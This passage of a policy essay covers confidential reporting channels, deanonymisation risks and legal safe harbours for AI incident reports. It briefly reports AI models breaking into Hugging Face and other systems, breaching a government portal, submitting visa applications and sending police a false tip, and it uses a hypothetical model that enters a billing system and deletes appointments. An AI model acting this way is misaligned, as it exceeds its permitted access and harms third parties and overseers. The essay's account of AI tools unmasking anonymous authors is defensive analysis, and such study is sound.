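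The FCA (Financial Conduct Authority), the UK's other main financial regulator, announced a combined fine of £642,430 on Staley. The two regulators found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he had lacked integrity. He had a conflict of interest and should have stayed away from the investigation. Until the end of 2020, Barclays had to tell both regulators every year about any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach* reports that New York's financial regulator also fined the bank.

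Staley could persuade himself that the search was allowed because the policy's protection depended on who wrote the letter, and nobody knew who had. A safer rule protects every anonymous report, whoever claims to have sent it, and requires the custodian's written permission before anyone looks for the author. At an AI company, this rule should also cover the security team, which can search staff email and access logs far more easily than Barclays could trace a postage stamp. Barclays later adopted procedures to avoid passing a report to the person it concerns, according to the law firm Orrick (2018).

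Regulators have also exposed whistleblowers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that an SEC lawyer questioning an executive of Pipeline Trading Systems produced a notebook that a whistleblower had supplied, and the executive recognised the handwriting.

Printed documents carry similar clues. In 2017 a news site showed the US government a leaked intelligence report to check that it was genuine. Creases suggested that someone had printed it, and an audit found that six people had done so. One of them, Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the site from a work computer. A custodian should therefore describe a document to the company instead of showing it.

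Requests for evidence can also expose the reporter. If an investigator asks the San Francisco company for the logs of one night, the manager will wonder who mentioned that night. The investigator could instead ask for a year of test logs, or send the same request to several developers as part of a routine review. Both take longer and produce more material to read, and the delay is hard to justify when a model may be causing harm now.

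### What the facts in a report give away

Suppose that the engineer's report says the model's passwords opened the company's live billing system, and only four people knew this. If the manager suspected them equally, each would have a one-in-four chance of being the author. But the engineer has already objected to the tests, and the manager thinks the engineer is five times as likely to have reported them as each of the others. The engineer's share of the suspicion is:

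5 ÷ (5 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 5/8, or 62.5%

Each of the other three has a probability of 1/8. If one of them wrote the report, the manager will probably still blame the engineer. The custodian should ask every reporter whether a colleague is likely to be blamed, because that person may also need a warning or legal advice.

Publishing less detail enlarges the anonymity set. The group sizes below are invented, and in every row the engineer remains five times as suspect as anyone else at the company.

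| Published version | People who could have known | Suspicion on the engineer | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 14 October a model's passwords opened a live billing system | 4 | 62.5% | Nothing |
| In October a model under test could reach a live system | 12 | 31% | The exact date and the system affected |
| This year a developer tested a model with access to live systems | 40 | 11% | The month, and so whether the problem is recent |
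| This year three developers tested models with access to live systems | 120 | 4% | What happened at each company |

The last row assumes that the custodian has waited for similar reports about two other companies, each with 40 possible authors and one known objector. A manager who recognises their own company's case can ignore the other two and is back at 11%. Reducing the engineer's figure even to 10% would require 45 colleagues under ordinary suspicion.

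Investigators lose most from these changes, because they can't request the right logs without a date. The custodian should therefore keep a detailed version for investigators and publish a vaguer one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a study of security incidents involving AI agents, similarly suggests adjusting the detail to the purpose, such as public release, technical reproduction or a court case.

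Removing names is rarely enough to hide a reporter's identity. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in one test, a commercial tool for deleting personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical texts. A harmless-looking word can reveal as much as a name. Occupational Health & Safety gives the example of a worker who complains about a "new" supervisor when only one team has a new supervisor.

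This problem arose when Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues gave 33 of the transcripts, in which the scientists discussed their past research, to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not fully verify them. In their wider tests, each search cost between $1 and $4.

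A large number of candidates also hides people less well than one might expect. When the same researchers tried to match LinkedIn profiles with anonymised accounts on a technology forum, their system found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. These people had long posting histories and had once linked their accounts publicly, so they were easier to find than the author of one short report. But the result suggests that cutting revealing details protects a reporter more than increasing the number of people who could have written the report.

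Custodians can also publish names by accident. In November 2019 the FCA answered a freedom-of-information request by posting a file on its website that contained the names of about 1,600 people who had complained about the regulator, some with addresses or phone numbers. The FCA discovered the mistake the following February. A second person should check the exact file before release, including hidden rows and document properties.

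### Whether AI can recognise the writer

A reporter's writing style can identify them even when the report contains no revealing facts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave language models 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews and their authors' identities had never been public. Without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author for 55% of the reviews. When the researchers gave it the conference's list of 3,672 reviewers, it named the right author for 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews.

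Accuracy depended heavily on how much the author had already published. Desai and colleagues had Fable 5.2 rate its familiarity with each reviewer. It correctly attributed 76% of reviews by the people it rated most familiar and none by those it rated unknown. On Reddit, it correctly attributed 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in a forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by users with no recent activity there.

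An AI researcher with a long list of papers and a blog is in more danger of being identified from their writing than an infrastructure engineer who has never published anything. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes an earlier Claude model naming her from only 125 words of unpublished text. But Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the model could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

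That is limited comfort to the engineer, because an employer has years of its staff's messages and documents. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary attribution software on known writing by nine people who posted Google reviews. The software scored 77 out of a possible 100 at telling their reviews apart. A company could train similar software on a team's internal messages, even if no one on the team has ever written in public.

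Such software doesn't need to be very accurate to add to existing suspicions. Suppose that it names the true author 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. If it names one of the engineer's quiet colleagues, that person's share of the suspicion rises from 1/8 to:

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 5 × 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.7 ÷ 1.4 = 50%

If the model names the engineer, the engineer's share rises from 62.5% to 92%. These accuracy figures are invented, but a manager may trust a confident answer from a real model. When Fable 5.2 was at least 25% confident in its answer, it was right 87% of the time. Someone who acted on those answers would still accuse the wrong person about one time in eight.

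### Rewriting and structured forms

The obvious defence is to have an AI rewrite the report. Desai and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the style of each text while keeping its meaning. For a separate set of private reviews, the share that two models could trace to their writers fell from about 41% to 15%. For Reddit comments, it fell only from 17% to 10% for one model and from 10% to 7% for the other. Both models were worse than Fable 5.2 at identifying writers, so the risk that remains after rewriting may be higher with the best model.

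Khan and colleagues got larger reductions by asking a model to describe the author's habits, such as sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation, and then to remove them. The attribution score fell from 77 to 21 for the nine reviewers and from 66 to 26 for ten bloggers. But when the attacker retrained the software on rewritten texts, the score for the reviewers rose back to 35. Random guessing among nine people would be right about 11% of the time. An employer that knows which rewriting tool a channel recommends could retrain its software in the same way.

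*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) proposes testing the text to find which features identify its author, then changing those features. The reporter can make the changes by hand if they don't want AI to rewrite the text.

Rewriting can also change what a report says. In an example from Khan and colleagues, a blogger's "article on human stupidity" became a piece about "human behavior patterns". A similar change could turn "nobody watched the logs" into "monitoring was limited", which is a much weaker warning. The reporter should approve the final wording, and the custodian should keep the original for investigators.

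The reporter should not paste a draft into an online chatbot, especially one made by their employer. Khan and colleagues used a small model that can run on an ordinary laptop, so a custodian could offer a rewriting tool that never sends the text anywhere.

A structured form removes most of the reporter's writing style by replacing sentences with tick boxes. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend avoiding narrative text and using categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. The closest evidence on how well this might work comes from a study of 34 recent research papers, in which Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name an author of 76% of the papers from the full text. When it saw only five topic keywords and had to suggest two researchers who worked on the problem, it named an author of 12%. The two tasks differ and neither involved incident forms, but the drop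 is large enough to make forms look promising.

A form can still be too precise. If it lists six companies, thirty safeguards and twelve months, there are 2,160 possible combinations. If 100 people report in a year, most combinations will be empty and nearly all the rest will contain one report. If the custodian leaves out the company, groups the safeguards into six types and gives only the quarter, there are 24 combinations, with an average of about four reports each. Readers can then see whether monitoring failures are becoming more common, but they can't learn how any of those failures happened.

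The custodian might publish a category only when it contains at least five reports. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that people who know such a rule can exploit it by planting reports, as they can with matching. The custodian should count only verified reports toward the five, and should publish on fixed dates.

For the few cases worth describing in full, someone on the custodian's staff should write the account from scratch, much as NASA's analysts remove identifying details from aviation reports. This takes more work than automatic rewriting, but it leaves none of the reporter's phrasing, and the writer can ask the reporter which facts would be dangerous to include.

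### After a breach

A custodian should warn reporters as soon as it has good reason to suspect a breach. P3's parent company was still waiting for its investigators when the theft became public. About a month later, the news site Cybernews reported that the hackers had put the data up for sale, according to *P3 Global Intel Data Breach?*, a page that recruits people for a possible lawsuit. A tipster who waited for official confirmation would have had weeks less to prepare.

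An anonymous reporter may be hard to reach after a breach. The custodian can leave messages in reporters' encrypted mailboxes, but it also needs a public notice for people who no longer check them. The notice should give the dates of the affected reports and explain whether the intruder could read the text, the replies or any names. If the intruder may have the mailbox passwords, the custodian should close the mailboxes and offer another way to get in touch. European data-protection law sets a useful minimum. An organisation normally has 72 hours to tell the authorities about a breach, and it must tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

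After a breach, reporters need a lawyer who works for them and not for the custodian. The custodian should arrange funding for this lawyer in advance, since it may face claims of its own after the breach. The lawyer can help the reporter save proof of when they reported and copies of past performance reviews, in case the employer later invents a reason to dismiss them. The lawyer should not write to the employer straight away, because a letter warning against retaliation would confirm the reporter's identity to a company that might not have worked it out. Legal protection may also have weakened by then. California's presumption of retaliation lasts 90 days from the report, so it won't help someone whose name leaks a year later.

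Someone outside the custodian should investigate the cause. Barclays' board learned of Staley's search only in early 2017, about six months after the search ended, and then commissioned an investigation and notified the regulators. According to Orrick, New York's regulator gave the bank credit for hiring an outside consultant to review its whistleblowing procedures. Investigators of an AI reporting channel should have access to every log of who opened a report. They should publish the cause and the number of people affected, without trying to identify them.

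There seems to be no reliable figure for how often confidential channels expose the people who use them. The cases above can't supply one, because a theft of 8 million tips makes the news but a manager's correct guess about who reported does not. Some exposed reporters may never learn that this is why their careers stalled. A custodian's clean record is also weak evidence of safety. P3's parent company had said before the hack that nobody had breached its tools in 20 years.

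## Limiting how a report can be used against its maker

A company that reports its own failure needs a limit on what other people may do with its report. Removing names does little to protect it, because the regulator usually has to know which company it is dealing with. An engineer whose name has already come out needs the same limit.

### Four kinds of protection

Suppose that the San Francisco company finally reads the logs of its overnight tests. It finds that the model used a working password to enter a customer's billing system, and it tells a regulator. Four kinds of rule could limit what happens next:

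- Immunity from penalties: the regulator can't fine the company for the break-in it reported.
- Evidentiary privilege: the customer can sue, but can't obtain the company's report or use it in court.
- Exemption from public-records requests: a rival developer can't get the report by asking the regulator for it.
- Reduced penalties for prompt disclosure: the regulator fines the company, but halves the fine because the report arrived within three days.

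Each of the four rules restrains different people. Immunity stops the regulator from using a report against its maker, but it doesn't stop a customer from doing so. An exemption from public records requests stops neither, and it is the only one of the four protections that California's SB 53 gives a company that reports an incident.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties in this way since the 1990s. It drops the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audits, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The company still has to pay back any money it saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm. Under the same terms, an AI developer would have to pay back what it saved by not monitoring its tests.

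### What hospitals got from the Patient Safety Act

The most ambitious American privilege for safety reports is in medicine. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that errors killed at least 44,000 patients a year in U.S. hospitals. Doctors and nurses were reluctant to write down what had gone wrong, because a patient's lawyer could demand the document. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

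Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose. The hospital collects the nurse's account, works out why the error happened and sends the results to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies errors from many hospitals. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act makes the account, the analysis and the organisation's advice privileged in state and federal proceedings, including disciplinary ones. It also exempts them from public-records requests. A judge can release them in a criminal case, but only after reading them privately and finding that they contain important evidence of a crime and that this evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

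The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, billing information or anything the hospital collects for another purpose. The patient's lawyer can still see the dose on the chart and question the nurse under oath.

Courts have disagreed about the words "for another purpose", because states also require hospitals to keep or file reports. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a woman who died after spinal surgery asked for a nurse's incident report. Kentucky's Supreme Court held that the federal privilege didn't apply, because state rules already required the hospital to keep such reports. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the same court relaxed that rule. It held that a hospital that met its state duties could keep the rest of its safety file private, and that if the hospital hadn't met them, a judge could pick out only what the state required. Florida's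 Supreme Court read the privilege more narrowly in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), relying partly on patients' right under the state constitution to see records of medical mistakes. By contrast, an Illinois appeals court in 2012 refused to let a state regulator have Walgreens' internal reports on its pharmacists' errors.

A hospital therefore can't always tell a nurse in advance whether an account will stay private. AI developers would have the same problem if Congress copied the Act while states kept adding reporting duties, since each new duty could remove the privilege from another set of documents.

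The official reviews show encouraging participation but contain little evidence about safety. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2010 that it was too early to judge the Act. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of those found it valuable, and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent further errors. Hospitals that did not take part often thought the work duplicated what they already did, and uncertainty about the legal protection was also a problem.

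These are the hospitals' own opinions, and privilege wasn't their only reason to join. Since 2017, larger hospitals have had to work with such an organisation, or do something equivalent, to be in the networks of plans sold on the federal health insurance marketplaces. The national database that was meant to pool the reports published its first figures only in 2019, fourteen years after the Act. An AI scheme that protected reports without funding anyone to compare them might take just as long to produce any lessons.

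### Mandatory reports without punishment in European aviation

European aviation avoids the conflict between protected and compulsory reports by protecting the compulsory ones. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, in force since November 2015, a mechanic who discovers that they fitted the wrong part to an aircraft must report it within 72 hours if it poses a significant safety risk. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the national aviation authority. People can also report lesser hazards voluntarily, with the same protection.

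In return, the authority may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach it knows about only from the report. The employer may not punish the mechanic on the basis of the report either, and must consult staff representatives before adopting internal rules on how this protection works. Each country must name a body to which workers can complain if an employer violates the protection. The reports are also closed to the public. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Dutch broadcaster had no right to see reports connected with the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17.

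The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct. It also doesn't cover a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. National criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor may pursue the mechanic. European aviation workers have more protection from their employer than American hospital staff do, but less in court.

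The gross negligence exception would matter a great deal in AI. An engineer who mistypes a network setting and lets a model reach the internet has made an ordinary mistake. A manager who hears that nobody is watching the model, and runs it again that night to save the launch date, is much closer to disregarding an obvious risk. A scheme that protected both of them equally would be hard to defend. But if the exception is vague, the engineer won't know whether a regulator will treat the mistake as gross negligence. The EU wording helps because it requires several conditions to be met at once, and an ordinary slip meets almost none of them.

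### What AI developers disclosed in 2026, and when

AI companies have so far mostly decided for themselves what to disclose. The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face by AI models that nobody had told to target it. According to OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

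OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, published a technical report and let in outside investigators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

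California officials said the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They think it's unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all, because the guidance that counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents isn't binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If Herbosch is right, the AI Office is enforcing a duty, but if the report was voluntary, other companies may conclude that reporting voluntarily will get them investigated.

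The other disclosures were slower or less direct.

| Incident | Who learned of it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | The Australian government, by email to a general public inbox | A month after OpenAI discovered it |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test | The public, once *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment | Nearly two months |
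| An Anthropic model submitted 20 real visa applications | The US government, then the public | Submitted in May and August, made public in October |
| An Anthropic model sent police a false tip | The Philadelphia police, then the public | Sent in July, detected in late September, police told in early October |

Hoefer points out that a candid report, showing what failed and what engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. Fear of lawsuits could therefore lead a company to delay reporting, but OpenAI said it stayed silent for a month in Australia because it was waiting to finish its internal investigation. It later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner. In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so legal protection would not have shortened that part.

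Fear of liability may have played a bigger part in incidents that companies didn't volunteer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had found them. A protected two-stage report would help with both problems. The company would send the bare facts within days and the full analysis later, and nobody could penalise it for an honest mistake in the first version.

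### GovAI's proposals and the White House memo

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the AI governance think tank published in September 2026, starts from the Hugging Face case. It has seven recommendations for lawmakers:

- make companies report near misses as well as incidents;
- include what models do during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of the more serious events;
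- require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- run trials of safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports;
- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would cover the unwatched overnight tests if lawmakers defined a near miss to include a standing practice. They would also fit poorly with a safe harbour copied from American medicine, because a compulsory near-miss report is the kind of document that the Kentucky and Florida courts refused to protect. A law that adopts the whole list should state explicitly that compulsory reports are protected, as the European aviation rules do.

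GovAI is right to ask for a trial before safe harbours become permanent. Near misses are the best place to start, since they seldom leave a victim who would lose evidence if the report were protected. The trial would show whether protection leads companies to report near misses they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

An older proposal, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, covers more of the incentives. It summarises a 2024 paper led by the law professor Noam Kolt, and combines liability safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a bond on joining and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith.

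The US government has begun to take a similar approach. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes a White House memo of 7 December that tells agencies to look for ways to ease the liability of companies that volunteer information about cyber threats. Companies must still fix the flaws they report. *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) quotes an instruction to "immediately review" existing policies.

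Agencies can waive their own penalties, but only legislation, not a memo, can create a privilege in court or stop a customer from suing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share threat data, but it is unclear whether the Act is still in force. Constantin reported in November that it would expire in December, and Stan writes that its protections lapsed in January, while Geller treats it as still in force. It is also unclear whether a company's own misbehaving model counts as a cyber threat under the memo.

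### Whether a safe harbour buries negligence

Suppose the customer in the billing case is a medical clinic, and a patient misses urgent treatment because the model deleted appointments. The company's internal report admits that managers had known for three weeks that nobody was watching. If that report is privileged, the patient's lawyer may never see the clearest evidence of negligence. A company could also put every embarrassing document into its safety file and claim that the whole file is protected.

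The usual reply is that a privilege can cover the report without covering the facts in it. The US Supreme Court made this distinction for conversations between lawyers and clients in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). Clients need not reveal what they told their lawyer, but they can't refuse to reveal a fact just because they mentioned it to the lawyer. Under such a privilege, the patient could still demand the logs, the managers' earlier emails and sworn testimony.

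This works only if the evidence survives and the patient can use it. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires companies to keep certain AI logs for at least six months, a period that may end before anyone recognises a slow-building attack. The rules also don't specify which of an agent's actions the logs must record. Even complete logs may be too difficult for an injured patient's lawyer to work through, since METR and Redwood Research struggled with OpenAI's. The patient also won't ask for logs without first learning that a model deleted the appointment.

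To qualify for a safe harbour, a company should therefore have to preserve the logs and earlier messages, tell the people affected and repair the fault. It should also split its report in two. A court could order the company to produce the factual part, which would give the times, the model, the systems it reached and the people harmed. Only the second part, in which staff explain why the incident happened and what they would change, would be privileged. A company that made false statements would lose all protection.

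Whether this hurts victims depends on what the company would have done otherwise. In an invented example, the company faces a $10 million fine and $20 million in claims. If it stays silent, the failure has a 20% chance of coming out anyway, so the expected cost of silence is 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million.

| Rules | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $6 million | $30 million |
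| Fine waived | $6 million | $20 million |
| Fine waived and analysis privileged, so claims succeed 25% of the time | $6 million | $5 million |
| Fine waived, no privilege, 70% chance that the failure comes out anyway | $21 million | $20 million |

Waiving the fine alone doesn't make reporting cheaper for the company than silence, because the victims' claims are larger than the fine. Adding the privilege makes reporting slightly cheaper. Victims then receive an expected $5 million, compared with $4 million if the company stays silent, even though the privilege weakens their case.

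They do far better in the last row, where they receive $20 million and the company reports without any privilege. The difference is that exposure is more likely in that row, and protecting insiders is one of the most direct ways to make it more likely. A government that offers companies a privilege but leaves their engineers unprotected might be giving up more than it needs to for the same candour. The figures leave out reputation, which could push a company either way, and real companies seldom know these odds.

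Use limits can also bind the companies that receive a report. Draft amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would legally protect a recipient of AI security information only if it used the information for security purposes and had internal controls to limit other uses. A rival that passed a warning about the San Francisco company's model to its own sales team would lose the protection.

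### When the company's privilege meets its own insider

If a privilege belongs to the company, the company can use it against the engineer who first raised the alarm. It might describe the overnight tests in a protected report, then accuse the engineer of leaking privileged material by telling the attorney general about the same tests. It might also name the engineer as the person who set up the passwords, and receive immunity while the engineer loses their job.

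The Patient Safety Act forbids a hospital to punish someone who reports in good faith to a patient safety organisation, or to the hospital intending it to pass the report on to one. If the hospital retaliates, the worker can sue for reinstatement and back pay, using privileged material in the suit. But the Act also allows fines for knowingly or recklessly disclosing protected material, and its rule against retaliation doesn't protect a nurse who goes to a newspaper. Other laws may protect a nurse who goes to a regulator.

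An AI law should go further and never let the privilege cover what an insider saw or did at work, even if the company's report describes the same events. It should also let insiders give the report itself to any authority in confidence and use it in a retaliation case. The SEC already forbids companies to hinder anyone from contacting it about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The company should also lose its immunity if it punishes the person who raised the problem.

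It also matters whether a company can still claim immunity after its engineer has gone to the regulator. If it can, it may wait to see whether anyone talks. If it can't, a company that receives an internal complaint may decide it is too late to gain anything from reporting. The US Justice Department adopted a compromise in 2024. A company can still earn lenient treatment if it reports the misconduct within 120 days of receiving an internal complaint and before the department contacts it, even if the employee reached the department first. A 120-day limit is far too long for a model running unwatched every night, but a limit of a few days would give the manager a reason to pass on the engineer's warning instead of trying to suppress it.

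## Getting people to report and measuring whether the channel works

A protected channel achieves nothing if staff don't use it. The best evidence on what makes people report comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly assign workers to different ways of reporting and compare what they disclose about their real jobs. Laboratory experiments also assign people at random, but the wrongdoing is part of a game and the stakes are small. Company records cover millions of real reports, but companies that receive many reports differ from the rest in other ways. Surveys that ask people whether they would report a hypothetical case are the weakest evidence, because saying yes carries no risk. Much of the research on anonymous channels relies on such surveys.

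### Letting staff deny that they complained

Suppose a custodian asks 100 people at the San Francisco company whether a manager has pressed them to weaken or hold back a safety finding in the past six months. Ten have been pressed, but they may not admit it if they could lose their jobs over a leaked "yes".

Hard garbling lets people who answer "yes" in a survey deny that they did. The survey software records every "yes" as "yes", but it also changes a random 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". If 10 of 100 people answer "yes", the software also records about 18 of the other 90 as "yes", for a total of about 28. A manager who obtains the records can't tell which of those people actually answered "yes".

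The custodian knows the flipping rate, so it can still work out the true share, t:

t + 0.2 × (1 − t) = 0.28

t = (0.28 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 10%

The chance that any one recorded "yes" is real is 10 ÷ 28, or 36%.

That is still more suspicion than the 10% for a person picked at random. The protection also weakens as complaints become more common. If half the staff had felt pressure, 60% of the records would be "yes" and each would have an 83% chance of being real. Repeating the survey weakens the protection too. Someone with nothing to report has only a 0.16% chance of having their answer flipped to "yes" four times in a row, so a person recorded as "yes" in four surveys almost certainly complained at least once. The custodian should delete the individual answers as soon as it has the total.

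An older method, randomised response, asks people to randomise their own answers. They might roll a die in private, say "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise tell the truth. But a frightened person can ignore the die and say "no". If everyone with nothing to report does that, a "yes" again identifies someone with something to report. In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder predict that randomised response will do no better than asking directly. With hard garbling, the software flips some answers itself, so nobody can opt out.

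### The garment-factory experiment

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested hard garbling at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers from 112 production teams outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to combinations of three treatments. In the first, workers heard that the system would record at least one in five answers as "yes". In the second, the interviewer first chatted with them about family and hobbies to build trust. In the third, workers did not have to name their supervisor or production team. A comparison group received none.

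Hard garbling raised reports of physical harassment by 290%, sexual harassment by 271% and threats by 45% relative to the comparison group. The first two percentages are so large partly because few people in that group reported harassment. All three increases were between four and five percentage points. The table pools everyone who was asked directly and everyone whose answers were garbled.

| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Estimated from garbled answers | Reported through the company's own channels |
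|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| Physical | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| Sexual | 2.8% | 7.7% | 1.9% |

For the last column, the researchers asked people who had directly disclosed harassment whether they had also reported it internally. Comparing this column with the garbled estimates suggests the company heard about roughly a quarter of the threats and sexual harassment and a sixth of the physical harassment. It may have heard about somewhat more, because the researchers couldn't ask people whose answers were garbled whether they had reported internally.

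Neither friendly conversation nor leaving out the supervisor and team had a clear effect on its own, although both may have helped when combined with garbling. Garbling raised reports of threats by 12 percentage points among men but by only 3 among women.

Reassurance might explain some of the effect, because the garbling script included the assurance that the system made it "safe to report an issue" and the direct questions did not. To check, interviewers asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, which is also a sensitive matter. Workers who had heard the garbling script were no more likely to say yes, which suggests that the script had not simply made them more trusting.

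The researchers have since replicated the main result in a community survey and a pilot. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a larger trial of 5,377 workers, with assurances kept as similar as possible across groups. The trial compares a flipping rate of 20% with one of 1%. If 1% works as well, organisations could get nearly the same candour with far fewer false records.

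The 2023 paper also argues that victims are often isolated. When one worker on a team reported sexual harassment, the chance that a second did was only 8%, so a matching escrow that waited for two reports would miss most such cases. But this estimate is based on an average of seven interviewed workers per team, and the full teams averaged 53. Some victims who appeared to be alone probably had colleagues with the same experience who weren't interviewed.

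### Where garbling would help an AI company

The experiment measured survey answers, and the only consequence of a "yes" was a slightly higher figure in a summary for senior managers. So it doesn't show that garbling would persuade anyone to make a formal complaint.

Garbling suits questions about safety pressure because many people can answer the same yes-or-no question and the custodian needs only the overall share of yes answers. It is a poor fit for reporting a single event, which requires details of which model did what, and when. If a custodian asked 30 engineers whether they had seen a model escape the previous night, and none had, the software would still record about six sightings. Nobody could investigate those sightings without questioning people who had reported nothing.

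Employers also have to respond mildly to the results of a garbled survey. In the example of 100 staff, 18 of the 28 recorded complaints are false, so disciplining the managers concerned would be unjust. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests sending managers on training or reviewing them more thoroughly each year. An AI company could have a second team check the safety tests in any large department where the estimated pressure is high.

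Small surveys need a more precise method. Suppose the company surveys 50 people and five have felt pressure. If the software decides independently whether to flip each "no", the estimate will typically be off by about seven percentage points. If it instead chooses exactly ten people in advance and records their answers as "yes" whatever they say, the typical error falls to about two points, but the protection is weaker if the records leak. In a team of five with exactly one automatic "yes", two recorded "yes" answers prove that somebody complained. The custodian should therefore never break the results down by small team.

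Staff also have to believe that the garbling really happens, so an outside organisation should run the survey. An outside organisation can still make mistakes. In Bangladesh, a respected university institute conducted the interviews, but the researchers had to discard 101 of them because one interviewer did not follow the procedure for entering answers.

### Anonymous reports and company hotlines

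Anonymity may encourage people to report, but it can also make their reports easier to ignore. *Study shows anonymous whistle-blowers less likely to be believed* (2010) describes research on members of audit committees, the company directors responsible for whistleblowing systems. They often took no action on an anonymous allegation, even of a very serious accounting breach, but often put significant resources into investigating an identical allegation that came with a name.

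A confidential channel can avoid some of this distrust. If the custodian knows the engineer's name, it can tell the company that it has confirmed where the engineer works and can ask them follow-up questions. The company then has less excuse to dismiss the report, and still doesn't learn who sent it.

Reports from people who did not see the problem themselves are also worth accepting. Stubben, Burris and colleagues, in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, analysed over two million reports made inside US companies. Managers were more likely to find secondhand reports credible, and to act on them, than firsthand ones, though a manager's belief doesn't prove that a report is true. A secondhand report might also protect the witness. If the San Francisco engineer tells a friend in another department, and the friend files the report, more people could plausibly have written it. But the friend will be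 able to answer fewer questions, and the manager may blame the engineer anyway.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) is the largest study of how companies use hotlines. It covers nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies, using records from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems. Personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment made up 55% of the reports, and workplace safety only 8%. An AI company that sends safety concerns to its general hotline should expect them to arrive among many unrelated complaints, so it needs a separate category for them and staff who can recognise an urgent one.

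Stubben and Welch found that companies that received more reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of their study. A one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use (a substantial but not extreme difference between companies) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. Stubben and Welch think that reports help managers fix problems before they become expensive.

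Better management could also explain both results, since well-run companies may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits. Companies with active hotlines were more profitable, and in a subsample of large companies, those with weaker governance used their hotlines less. The study is strong evidence against treating a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company, but much weaker evidence that installing a hotline prevents harm.

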